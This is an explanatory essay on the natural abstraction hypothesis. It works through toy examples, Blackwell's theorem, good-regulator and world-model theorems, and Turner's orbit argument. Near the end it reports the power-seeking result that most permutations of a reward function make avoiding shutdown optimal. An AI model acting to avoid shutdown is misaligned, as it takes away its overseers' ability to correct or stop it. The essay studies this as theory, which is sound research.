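# How claims that most agents would share an abstraction depend on the assumed distribution over goals

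## What does it mean to say that most agents would use an abstraction?

An abstraction is a summary of the state of the world that keeps only some distinctions. For example, a thermometer reading tells you the average energy of the air in a room but not the paths of the molecules. No person, animal or machine can represent the world in full detail, so every agent has to summarise it, though not necessarily in the same way. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call an abstraction natural if a wide range of agents would come to use it.

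This form of the idea, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis, comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he divided it into three claims. The first is that many kinds of agents that arose under selection pressure in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions humans use. The third is that they consist of information that still matters far from its source, because noise wipes out nearly everything else on the way.

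Filan asked what counts as a lot of agents, and which class of agents Wentworth had in mind. Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not address this yet, though he had begun to think of agents as things that influence distant parts of the world, which they can do only through information that travels that far. Nobody has a list of the possible agents to count, so a claim about "most agents" depends on how one weights the possibilities, and two people who weight them differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same abstraction.

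### The claims inside the hypothesis

In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) separate the universality hypothesis, which claims that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, from a mathematical proposal about what those abstractions are (roughly, information recoverable from many different parts of a system). They then divide the universality hypothesis further, using a rotating gear as the running example.

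On this account, most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same fairly small set of abstractions. One system may track the gear's speed, another its temperature and another its mass, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom.

The set of abstractions is also supposed to be roughly discrete. The claim is that agents use speed and temperature themselves, rather than any of the continuous range of blends of the two that they could in principle track.

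A separate claim is that general-purpose systems can learn all of the natural abstractions, whether or not they use them. For instance, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but would pick one up from a few examples. Chan and colleagues add that humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems these claims cover.

These claims depend on goals in different ways. Whether *most* systems draw their abstractions from the same set depends on which systems are counted, and Chan and colleagues report that this was not yet clear; Wentworth's guess at the time was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". Chan and colleagues also grant that the optimal abstractions may differ slightly between systems with different values, although under the hypothesis this variation is very small. The claim about ability depends least on goals, since a system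 that can learn any natural abstraction can do so whatever its current goal is. It is also weaker than it sounds, because it does not settle which abstractions the system will represent internally at a given moment.

A selection theorem proves that systems under a certain kind of selection pressure end up with a certain property. When Chan and colleagues wrote, no selection theorem implied any version of the universality hypothesis. They thought most of the evidence for it came from intuition, examples and experiments.

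This matters in practice because some alignment plans involve finding a human concept inside a trained AI and making the AI pursue it. Wentworth calls his version "retargeting the search". These plans assume that the AI has the concept. In the luckiest case that Chan and colleagues describe, human values are natural abstractions, most AI systems learn them, and even crude methods of pointing a system at them might work. If an AI does not form human concepts by default, "pointing" is the wrong way to describe the task, and they suggest that more of the effort may have to go into getting the AI to use those concepts.

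### Abstractions as partitions

*Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* (2023) presents a small game as the simplest setting in which to state the hypothesis formally. An agent observes the state of the world and writes itself a message chosen from a limited set. It then acts on the message alone, and its payoff depends on the state and the action. The agent's abstraction is the rule that maps states to messages.

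If each state always produces the same message, the abstraction is a partition: it sorts the states into groups, and the agent treats all the states in a group alike. The names of the messages do not matter, only the sorting. The agent's capacity is the number of groups it can keep apart. Its goal is a utility function, U(x, a), which gives a score to every combination of a state x and an action a. The value of a partition f to an agent with goal U is the expected score when the agent picks the best action for each group:

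V(f, U) = sum over groups g of [ the maximum over actions a of ( sum over states x in g of P(x) · U(x, a) ) ]

Here P(x) is the probability of the state x. The restriction on capacity makes the question interesting. As *Natural Abstraction* points out, an agent with as many messages as states can record the state and choose the best action every time, so agents with different goals would have nothing to disagree about.

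In a simple example, an object is big or small and red or blue, and all four combinations are equally likely. The agent can store one bit, so it can sort the objects into two groups. It then has to guess a property of the object, and a correct guess scores 1. The property is size under some goals, colour under others, and parity under a third kind. Parity is whether the two digits match when big and red are each written as 1, and small and blue as 0.

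An agent that has to guess the size and has stored the size is always right. If it has stored the colour instead, it knows, say, that the object is red. Half of the red objects are big, so it is right half the time. The same goes for every mismatch among the three features, parity included, because knowing any one of them gives no information about either of the others. Now let p_i be the weight on the goals that concern feature i, with the three weights adding up to 1. An agent that stores feature i is right with probability 1 when the goal concerns that feature and 1/2 otherwise, so on average it is right with probability

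p_i · 1 + (1 − p_i) · 1/2 = 1/2 + p_i/2.

With equal weights this comes to 0.667 for all three features, so none stands out. With weights of 0.80 for size, 0.15 for colour and 0.05 for parity, the figures are 0.90, 0.575 and 0.525, and size looks like the natural thing to remember, even though the objects and the agent's memory are the same as before.

The example includes parity because people would call it an odd thing to notice about an object. But as a partition it has the same form as the others, with two groups of two states each. So whatever makes parity seem less natural than colour must come from something other than the list of states.

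### Three readings of "most"

The claim that most goals favour abstraction A over abstraction B could mean at least three things. Even when everyone accepts the same weights for the goals, it can be true in one sense and false in another.

It could be a statement about the *pairwise share*. Add up the weight of the goals under which an agent does better with A than with B, and compare it with the weight of those under which it does better with B. This asks very little of the measure over goals. One needs the weights, and for each goal one needs to know which abstraction comes out ahead, but not by how much. (One also needs some rule for ties. An agent that has to guess the parity does equally badly with size and with colour.)

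Pairwise shares can form a cycle. Suppose the agent guesses the size, colour and parity of each object, and consider three goals with equal weight. The first gives 3 points for the right size, 2 for the right colour and 1 for the right parity. The second gives 3 for colour, 2 for parity and 1 for size. The third gives 3 for parity, 2 for size and 1 for colour. Under each goal, the agent expects 4.5 points if it stores the feature worth 3, 4.0 if it stores the feature worth 2, and 3.5 if it stores the feature worth 1. So size beats colour under two goals out of three, colour beats parity under two out of three, and parity beats size under two out of three, as in the paradox of majority voting. *Natural Abstraction* gives an example of such a cycle under a measure that is uniform over all the ways of assigning a set of scores to outcomes, and rejects the pairwise share for that reason.

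A *best-option share* avoids the circle. It adds up the weight of the goals for which A is the best abstraction available, which gives each abstraction a single number, and numbers can always be ranked in order. However, the measure no longer suffices on its own, because the share also depends on which abstractions are available. In the example just given, each of the three features is the best thing to store for a third of the goals. If parity is no longer available, the agent that used to store it moves to size, which then has two thirds against one third for colour, even though neither feature has changed.

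Or the claim could be about the *average payoff*, the weighted sum of V(A, U) over all goals. This uses the most information, since a large gain under one goal can outweigh small losses under several others. It also requires the most, because the utility functions must be put on a common scale. Multiplying all of a utility function's scores by ten or adding a constant leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, so without a common scale the size of the numbers is arbitrary.

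Rescaling a utility function can change which abstraction has the highest average payoff, even though it changes no agent's behaviour. Suppose the three simple goals still have equal weights, but the colour goal gives 10 for a correct guess instead of 1. The average payoff from storing colour is then (0.5 + 10 + 0.5)/3, or about 3.67, compared with about 2.17 for storing size or parity, so the three no longer tie. *Natural Abstraction* suggests in a footnote that this could be fixed by treating each utility function as a direction in space and ignoring its length. That seems sensible, but it is another choice in addition to the weights.

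An agent with one bit has more than three ways to use it, which makes it easier to see how far the readings can differ. There are seven ways to sort four states into two groups. Three of them are size, colour and parity, and the other four single out one state from the rest. Take an agent that stores only whether the object is both big and red. A quarter of the time it is, and the agent can answer any question about it. Otherwise, two of the three remaining kinds of object are small, so the agent guesses "small" and is right two times in three. It therefore gets the size right with probability 1/4 + 3/4 · 2/3 = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.75 for colour and for parity, so the agent's average accuracy across the three goals is 0.75 however they are weighted.

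| What the agent stores | Best option for (equal weights) | Average payoff (equal weights) | Best option for (0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05) | Average payoff (0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1/3 of goals | 0.667 | 0.80 of goals | 0.900 |
| Colour | 1/3 of goals | 0.667 | 0.15 of goals | 0.575 |
| Parity | 1/3 of goals | 0.667 | 0.05 of goals | 0.525 |
| Whether it is big and red | none | 0.750 | none | 0.750 |

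With equal weights, the big-and-red bit has the highest average payoff in the table. It also beats each feature on the pairwise share, by two thirds to one third. Yet it is not the best option for any goal. A feature has a higher average payoff than the bit only when 1/2 + p_i/2 exceeds 3/4, which requires more than half of the total weight to be on that feature.

The right reading depends on who is choosing. *Natural Abstraction* mentions that the different utility functions can represent different agents or different tasks that a single agent faces, and that the two interpretations sometimes diverge, as they do here. If there are many agents and each knows its own goal, each will store the feature it needs, and none will store the big-and-red bit. If a single agent must fix its memory before it learns what it will have to guess, and all three tasks are equally likely, it should store the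 big-and-red bit or one of its three counterparts.

Wentworth's hypothesis is about what many separate agents end up using, so the closest match to it is the share of agents for whom an abstraction is the best option. The average payoff across goals is often easier to calculate, but an abstraction with a high average may be a compromise that no agent with a settled goal would pick.

### Where the weights come from

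All three readings need a measure over goals, that is, a rule that gives weights to sets of possible goals. With a short list of goals, one can count them, which amounts to equal weights, but the result depends on how one draws up the list. Suppose that twenty jobs involve these objects. Sixteen depend on size (packing, lifting, stacking and so on), three on colour and one on parity. Counting each job once gives weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, while counting each *feature* once gives a third each. Both are "equal weights", but only the first makes size special.

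Utility functions in general can assign any real numbers as scores, so there are infinitely many goals, and "more than half of them" has no meaning until one chooses a measure over them. Leaving a goal out is also a choice of measure, since it gives that goal no weight. The big-and-red bit scores zero on the best-option share only because the example leaves out the goal of guessing whether an object is big and red. More generally, *Natural Abstraction* shows that for any partition there is a goal for which it is the only best partition of its size, namely the goal that rewards the agent for naming the group that the state belongs to. Since every abstraction is the best of its size for some possible goal, a claim that some abstractions are natural has to be a claim about how much weight to give the goals that each abstraction serves best.

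If the question is about a particular AI, the obvious candidate for the weights is our own probability distribution over the goals its training might produce. *Natural Abstraction* agrees that this is the distribution we really want, but notes that nobody knows it in advance. The fallback is to look for conclusions that hold for a whole class of measures, such as all those that stay the same when we permute the outcomes.

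### Where the question has come up

The most direct challenge to the hypothesis on this point is a thought experiment in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). An agent plays on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. It sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the color of the pixel under the cursor. Its program has to be short, so it cannot list what to do for every pixel. One agent scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A second, otherwise identical agent scores for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square. The first will presumably write its program in terms of top and bottom, and the second in terms of rim and middle.

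The geometry supports this, though nobody ran it as an experiment. The top and bottom halves each contain ten of the twenty rim pixels and eight of the sixteen inner ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. The two agents are in the same position as the agent that stores size and the agent that stores colour.

The post concludes that systems need similar utility functions to converge. If the hypothesis also requires this, alongside similar senses, environments and constraints, the "wide variety" of systems starts to look rather narrow. The post lists several ways to address this, including defining "wide variety" and "similar" properly.

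Wentworth replied in the comments that systems do not need similar utility functions to converge, and that a failure to converge across different ones would be among the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. His claim does require that the goals and the environment reward fairly general-purpose capabilities, and that the system actually acquire them. A narrower agent will typically use some subset of the natural abstractions, and narrow agents with different goals may use different subsets.

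This answers the pixel game, where neither agent needs to be good at anything except colouring in. But it also restricts the goals being considered. It excludes goals that a narrow skill can satisfy, or counts them only towards the weaker claim about subsets, so the hypothesis rests mainly on goals that reward general competence. There may be good reasons for that, particularly if one is worried about general-purpose AI. Still, the hypothesis becomes a claim about most goals *of a certain kind*, and somebody has to say how large and varied that kind is.

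In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a published exchange with Wentworth, Soto (2024) began by asking whether there was a write-up of the point that natural abstractions depend on one's goals. There wasn't. They argued about whether the pressure of a gas is a useful summary for someone who only cares about a single particle, and then Soto turned to alignment. He asked why a plan to find human concepts inside a trained AI would still work if, by the time anyone looked, the AI had already developed a goal about "molecular squiggles" and some of its abstractions had shifted to track them.

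Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence, such as winning a game in which the players learn only late what counts as winning. Until then, they benefit from gathering resources and information and building tools that will be useful whatever the winning condition turns out to be. An agent shaped by situations like this will track many abstractions and be able to learn others when it needs them.

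In the four-object example, this is the agent that has to fill its memory before it learns its goal. With two bits, it stores the object exactly, so it can answer any question and use size, colour and parity. With one bit and equal weights, it stores the big-and-red compromise, which matches none of the concepts that agents with settled goals would use. The argument therefore requires a good deal of capacity as well as uncertainty about the goal. Neither of them tried to estimate how much capacity is enough in the real world. Soto found the expectation of convergence reasonable but said he would eventually like more quantitative arguments for it.

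In his afterthoughts he proposed removing the dependence on goals by integrating over all observers and goals, or over some subclass of them. A natural abstraction would then be one that is "on average a good summary stat for most observers (and goals)". He added that "on average" would probably be tricky to define. The proposal combines two of the readings, an average and a "most", which can pick out different abstractions, as the table shows.

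Soto also wrote that a definition based on such an average will not be of much use if different observers have quite different natural abstractions, and that what matters is how much convergence there is. The equal-weights case illustrates his worry. Storing size gives the right answer 67% of the time on average, which is better than a coin toss, but two thirds of the agents have not stored it and, with one bit each, cannot tell a big object from a small one. Someone who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the agents broadly share the concept of size.

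## Is there an abstraction that every goal would choose?

If agents with every possible goal did at least as well with abstraction A as with abstraction B, A would come out at least level however the goals were weighted, whether one compared pairwise shares, best-option shares or average payoffs. It therefore helps to know how much agents with different goals agree on before choosing any weights. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that they would agree on very little if their goals were unrestricted.

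### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell compared information sources, which are slightly more general than partitions because the same state of the world can produce different messages, with probabilities that depend on the state.

Source B is a *garbling* of source A if one can produce B's messages from A's messages alone, by adding noise or throwing something away. For example, take the objects that are big or small and red or blue. A worn label that shows the right size nine times out of ten is a garbling of the size, because anyone who knows the size can imitate the label by misreporting it one time in ten. In symbols, B is a garbling of A if there is a randomising rule G such that

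B(m′ | x) = sum over messages m of [ G(m′ | m) · A(m | x) ]

for every state x and every message m′. G depends on A's message but not on the state.

Blackwell's theorem is that A is at least as good as B for every goal exactly when B is a garbling of A. One direction is easy to prove, because an agent with A can apply the rule G itself and then do whatever it would have done with B, so it can't be worse off.

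For the other direction, suppose that B is not a garbling of A. We need to find a goal that B serves better than A does. Let the available actions be the messages of B, so that an agent with B can repeat the message it receives. This gives a pattern of behaviour, meaning a probability for each action in each state. An agent with A cannot reproduce that pattern, because doing so would require the rule G, which we assumed does not exist.

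The patterns that A allows form a convex set, because an agent that can follow either of two patterns can also choose between them at random. The set also includes its boundary, so some plane separates it from B's pattern. The plane's coefficients give a number u(x, a) for each state and action. The sum of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each action in each state, is higher for B's pattern than for any pattern A allows. Setting U(x, a) = u(x, a)/P(x) therefore gives a goal under which B has the higher expected score. Dividing by P(x) cancels the state probabilities, so the result holds however likely each state is, as long as every state can occur.

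A claim about every goal has to hold for this one too, even though the proof doesn't show that anyone would have it. The goal may be as strange as caring about parity.

Between two partitions, garbling means merging groups. Partition A is at least as good as partition B for every goal only if A is a refinement of B, meaning that B is either the same as A or the result of merging some of A's groups. Merging reduces the number of groups, so no partition is at least as good for every goal as a different one with the same number of groups. Requiring all goals to agree therefore rules out none of the seven ways to sort the four objects into two groups, and none of the about 45 billion ways to sort 20 states into four groups.

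Even a partition with more groups can be less useful for some goals. Suppose an agent sorts the four objects into three groups: big and red, big and blue, and small. This carries 1.5 bits of information, against 1 bit for the colour. But an agent that has to guess the colour from the three groups is right only 75% of the time, because it must guess at random whenever the object is small. To be at least as useful as another abstraction for every goal, an abstraction must contain all the information in the other, not just more information in total.

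### How a shared world can produce agreement

In Blackwell's theorem, a goal can score every combination of state and action separately. The 2023 post that introduced the message game later partly restricts this scoring.

It first assumes that goals depend only on the agent's action and some part of the world, which it calls the system. No agent then needs distinctions that give no information about the system. If no goal depends on colour, for example, two groups, big and small, are enough for every agent in the four-object world. However, this assumption produces agreement only if an agent has room for everything relevant to the system. If the objects come in four sizes and the agent has only two groups, splitting the sizes in the middle will work best for some goals, and separating the largest from the rest will work best for others.

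Agreement is stronger when all agents also share the same means of getting what they want. In this version, a common rule determines which outcome follows from each action in each state, and goals assign value only to outcomes. Agents with different goals may then need the same facts to achieve them.

The post gives an abstract example, which is easier to picture as a vending machine. The machine displays one of four letters and one of five digits, and all 20 combinations are equally likely. The agent orders one of ten products by naming either the letter or the digit on the display. Naming the correct digit always gets it the product. Naming the correct letter gets it the product 99% of the time and otherwise nothing. A wrong answer gets it nothing. The agent has to store its message about the display first and then order from memory.

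With four groups, the agent should store the letter, which gets it its favourite product 99% of the time. If it tried to use the digit instead, it would have to put two of the five digits in the same group, and it would succeed only 80% of the time. Even putting one of the 20 displays in the wrong letter group would lower its success rate to about 94%. It makes no difference which product the agent likes best. (An agent that would rather get nothing can name a letter that the machine never shows, so it does equally well with any abstraction.)

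With five groups, the agent should store the digit and always get what it wants. If it keeps the four letters, the best it can do is use the fifth group to single out one digit, which gives a success rate of 99.2%. So every agent that wants a product switches from storing the letter to storing the digit, and knowing the letter tells you nothing about the digit.

This is a difficulty for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is supposed to cover systems as different as humans and AI models. Two agents with the same goal, one with four groups and one with five, share no information about the display, even though the goals agree completely at each capacity. The post shows that the example extends to a chain of any length, with a new and unrelated favourite at each step. One possible solution it mentions is that an agent may not need to store a summary to use it. For instance, people can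 reason about the DNA that trees of one species share without knowing the sequence. But the post has no formal model of when this would be enough.

In another of its examples, agreement disappears and then returns. Suppose the machine shows one of four letters and one of ten digits, giving 40 equally likely displays. Naming the letter still works 99% of the time. Each of the ten products also has a special code that always works on one display and fails on all the others. The special display is different for each product, and each letter also appears on some ordinary displays.

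With four groups, every agent again stores the letter. With five, an agent should give a separate group to the display on which the code for its favourite product works, which raises its success rate from 99% to 99.025%. Agents with different favourites separate different displays, so they disagree until they have 14 groups, enough to give each of the ten special displays its own group and sort the rest by letter.

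The post's figure of 14 follows from a version with one special display per product, but it does not fit the formula printed there. Under that formula, the certain method works on four displays for each product, one for each letter. All 40 displays are then special for somebody, so agreement returns only at 40 groups, when the agent stores the display exactly.

In both versions, the agents disagree only mildly at five groups. They all still keep the letters apart, and they differ only over how to gain another 0.025 percentage points. If the penalty for using a fifth group were larger than that gain, none of them would use one, and they would all keep storing the letter. According to the post, practically useful natural abstractions would need this kind of pattern, in which agents with different goals choose the same abstraction at a fairly low capacity and have little to gain from more.

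The post acknowledges that these environments were designed to produce the agreement. They prove that complete agreement is possible, but leave open whether the real world resembles them. The agreement covers every goal about what comes out of the machine, but leaves out some other goals about the machine. For example, an agent that earns a point for guessing the digit, rather than for getting a product, would prefer to store as much as it can about the digit, even with four groups.

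### Remembering evidence before the task is known

Agents can also come to share an abstraction because each one may face a variety of tasks. The best-known argument of this sort goes back to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They used "regulator" to mean anything that acts to keep an outcome within a narrow range.

Conant and Ashby's paper is titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but it proves much less than that, as Wentworth (2021) explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. It shows that the best regulator, if it has no unnecessary randomness, always does the same thing in the same state of the system. But by that standard, a device that copies its input to its output counts as a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the result to regulators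 that see only part of the system, and notes that such theorems describe a regulator's behaviour and don't determine its internal structure.

Wentworth's repair adds a memory and a delay. The agent first makes an observation, X, and stores some information about it in a memory, M. It then makes a second observation, Y, from which it learns what game it is playing. It has to choose its action using only M and Y, and its payoff depends on that action and on the state of some system, S. The agent must play every game as well as it could if it knew both X and Y, and it uses the memory that holds the least information needed to do so.

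The theorem is about the agent's *posterior*, the probability of each state of S given X. Wentworth calls a set of games sufficiently rich if any two observations that lead to different posteriors have different best strategies in at least one game.

For example, suppose S is whether it will rain tomorrow. The agent hears one of three equally likely forecasts, which give the chance of rain as 20%, 30% or 90%. Later someone offers it a bet, which it may decline. An even bet wins 0.50 if it rains and loses 0.50 if it doesn't, so the expected gain is p − 0.50, where p is the chance of rain. The agent should accept this bet only after the 90% forecast. If it never faces any other bet, it can forget the difference between the 20% and 30% forecasts.

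A second, long-odds bet wins 0.75 if it rains and loses 0.25 if it doesn't. Its expected gain is p − 0.25, so the agent should accept it after a 30% forecast but not after a 20% forecast. With both bets in the set, any two of the three forecasts call for different decisions on at least one bet. The set is therefore sufficiently rich for these forecasts, and the agent has to remember which one it heard.

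The general proof has the same two parts. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the best strategy is the same after both, so storing the difference would waste memory. If they lead to different posteriors, some game calls for different strategies, and an agent that has merged the two observations will play that game worse than it could have. So M has to separate observations exactly when their posteriors differ. (Wentworth assumes, to keep the proof short, that there is only one best strategy.)

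A sufficiently rich set of games can be quite small. It needs only one game to distinguish each pair of posteriors, so k² games are more than enough for k different posteriors, according to the message-game post. The post also says that a set rich enough for every possible system would have to include games arbitrarily close to every possible task.

Wentworth concludes that M must store exactly the posterior, but the same post corrects him on where the information has to be. In the rain example, the memory can contain only the labels "first", "second" and "third". Forecasts of 22%, 31% and 88% would lead to the same three labels as forecasts of 20%, 30% and 90%. An agent that can make the right decision under *any* goal about the rain still needs the numbers. For instance, a bet worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 21% would be a mistake after a forecast of 20% but a good idea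 after 22%. But the numbers can be in the part of the agent that turns a label and a goal into an action, even before any forecast arrives. The two parts together contain the full posterior, so somebody who inspected only the memory might find a label and no probability.

The theorem implies that agents will all sort their observations in the same way if they face any sufficiently rich set of games about S, play perfectly and waste no memory. But how much they summarise depends on S. If every observation leads to a different posterior, they have to keep all the observations separate, and they agree only because none of them has left anything out.

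### General agents and world models

The agent in the rain example acts once. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that act over many steps, and ask whether an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states and actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can reach any state from any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

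The simplest goals in their family are to reach one of a given set of states, or to take a given action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of subgoals is its *depth*. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest sequence.

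Under the regret bound, the agent's probability of success on each goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can present such an agent with goals and watch what it does can work out an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), with an error of at most

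√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P stands for the true probability. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Depth can make up for a lot of incompetence. With δ at 0.9, so that the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the limit at depth 1,001 is still about 0.07.

In the proof, we offer the agent choices similar to the bets on rain. Suppose we want to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. We give the agent the goal of returning to s and taking action a 100 times, with s′ following either at most r times or more than r times. The agent must commit to one of these alternatives with its first action. We then repeat the choice with a higher r each time. If a perfect agent first switches to "at most r" when r reaches 30, the probability of s′ must be close to 0.30. An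 imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why δ appears in the formula.

For each probability, the proof needs only about n goals of this kind, a tiny fraction of the family, since the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that even simpler goals are enough. Each has just two alternative sequences, such as getting s′ several times in a row or missing it several times in a row. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

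However, even a very large number of goals may not be enough to require a world model if they are the wrong kind. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities. If one button turns on a lamp more often than another, an agent that wants the lamp on at the next step needs to know which button is better, but not whether that button works 60% or 90% of the time. An agent would therefore not need a world model under a measure that put all its weight on immediate goals, however many goals the measure included.

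The theorem also depends on what the goals refer to. Cifuentes extends it to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the full state. The second extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the underlying states and the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the theorem can fail. For example, when every state looks the same, the best policies for such goals do not depend on the transition probabilities.

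Some knowledge is also unnecessary for any of these goals. Richens and colleagues describe an environment with two variables that change together, where one causes the other. An agent can plan perfectly for every goal in the family without knowing which is the cause. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with a sufficiently wide range of changes to the environment itself. So agents that share all of these goals could still disagree about causes, unless they also had to adapt to similar changes.

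The theorem is also limited as evidence for natural abstractions. It takes the list of states as given and shows that the agent's policy contains the transition probabilities between them, but it does not identify a coarser description that all general agents would use. The closest it comes is allowing agents to neglect rare events. If a transition has probability 0.01, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 101, the limit on the error is about 0.015. This is more than the probability itself, so an agent could treat the transition as impossible and still meet the regret bound. Richens and colleagues also stress that finding a world model in the policy does not prove that the agent uses it to plan.

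The researchers tested the method on agents that broke its central assumption, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Good performance on average was enough in this case. This is encouraging for anyone who doubts that real agents will satisfy a bound for *every* goal, though the result comes from a single small environment. It also raises the question of weights again, because an average over goals requires them.

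### When the weights matter

The *support* of a measure is the set of goals to which it gives any weight. Some of these results depend only on the support. If one abstraction within the agent's capacity is the best available for every goal in the support, it has the highest average payoff whatever the weights are. Any abstraction that does worse for some goal in the support loses that goal's weight times the shortfall from its average, and it can't make up the loss on other goals because it does no better on any of them.

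An agent in the rain example that can store three labels is in this position. It should keep the three forecasts apart whether it has a 99% chance of facing the even bet and a 1% chance of facing the long-odds bet, or the reverse. It could merge two of the forecasts without loss only if one of the chances were zero.

Now suppose the agent can store only two labels, so it has to merge two of the forecasts. Merging 20% with 30% loses nothing on the even bet and an average of about 0.017 on each long-odds bet. Merging 30% with 90% loses nothing on the long-odds bet but an average of about 0.067 on each even bet. Merging 20% with 90% is always worse than merging 20% with 30%.

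| What the agent can store | Best if 10% of bets are long-odds | Best if 90% are long-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 20% / 30% / 90% | 20% / 30% / 90% |
| Two labels | 20% or 30% / 90% | 20% / 30% or 90% |

If q is the share of long-odds bets, the two good options are equally good when 0.05q/3 = 0.20(1 − q)/3, which gives q = 0.8. An agent that doesn't know which bet is coming should therefore merge 20% with 30% unless more than 80% of the bets are long-odds ones. But if many agents each know which bet they will face, the more common abstraction changes at 50%. When the share is between 50% and 80%, most agents that know their bet use one abstraction, while an agent that doesn't know its bet should use the other.

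The weights can be unimportant even when capacity is short. At the first vending machine, an agent with four groups can't get a perfect score, but the same abstraction is best for every goal that favours some product. The weights matter when no abstraction that fits the agent's capacity is best for every goal in the support. In the message game, this is usually the case below full capacity, unless the environment has special structure like the vending machine's.

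The choice of goals still matters when only the support of the distribution counts. If the support includes every possible goal, Blackwell's theorem applies again, and the only partition that serves them all is the one that separates every state. Agreement on a coarser partition requires leaving some goals out, and adding a single goal to the support can require a new distinction. With unlimited memory, this is true even if that goal has a weight of one in a billion.

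Real agents have to be more selective. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a model as capturing selected properties relevant to its purpose, not every detail of reality. For an agent with several possible purposes, the weights help determine which properties are worth storing. In the rain example, keeping 20% and 30% apart is worth about 0.017 times the share of long-odds bets. If that share is 1%, a third label gains the agent only about 0.00017 per bet, and the agent should do without the label if storing it costs more than that. The long-odds bet makes the set of games sufficiently rich, but an agent that faces it so rarely may have no reason to remember the difference between 20% and 30%.

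## What does counting permutations of goals show?

Assigning a weight to every goal requires deciding how likely each goal is relative to every other. It takes fewer assumptions to compare each goal only with its permutations, or shuffled versions of itself. Alexander Turner and several colleagues developed this method to study whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but it also works for abstractions.

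### The orbit argument

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the game can end only in these three ways, and that an agent's goal gives 10 points for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. That agent goes left. There are six ways to assign the same three scores:

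| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Survival is best under four of the six goals and death under two. The count is the same for any three different scores, because there are two outcomes on the right and one on the left. These six goals form a permutation orbit, the set of all goals made from a single goal by shuffling which outcomes get which scores.

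The general argument concerns two sets of outcomes, A and B. Suppose n shuffles each turn any goal that favours A into one that favours B, and they never produce the same goal twice. Then each goal in the orbit that favours A yields n goals in the orbit that favour B, so at least n times as many goals in the orbit favour B as favour A. In Pac-Man, n is 2, because we can swap the ghost's score with either the cherry's or the apple's.

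This holds in every orbit, so it holds under every symmetric measure, which is one that gives a goal the same weight as its shuffled versions. The result doesn't depend on whether scores of 10, 5 and 0 are more likely than scores of 100, 1 and 0.

The agent doesn't have to be good at pursuing its goal, either. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from A to B in this way. For instance, an agent might take a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, go to the ghost if the number is 1, and go to the fruit otherwise. It has no utility function, but five of its six settings lead to survival. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that goes to the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent isn't retargetable.

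*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies the argument to agents that collect a reward at every step. It compares the options an agent has after going left with those it has after going right. Suppose the right-hand side contains a copy of everything on the left, using different states. Then, under certain conditions on the environment's layout, going right is optimal for at least half of the reward-function permutations that make one direction better than the other. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, while an agent that maximises its long-run average reward can usually end up in many other places, so most permutations of its reward function make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

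### From outcomes to abstractions

*Natural Abstraction* applies the argument to the version of its message game in which a shared world determines the outcome of each action and goals depend only on outcomes. In this version, an abstraction matters only through the outcomes it lets the agent bring about and the probabilities of those outcomes.

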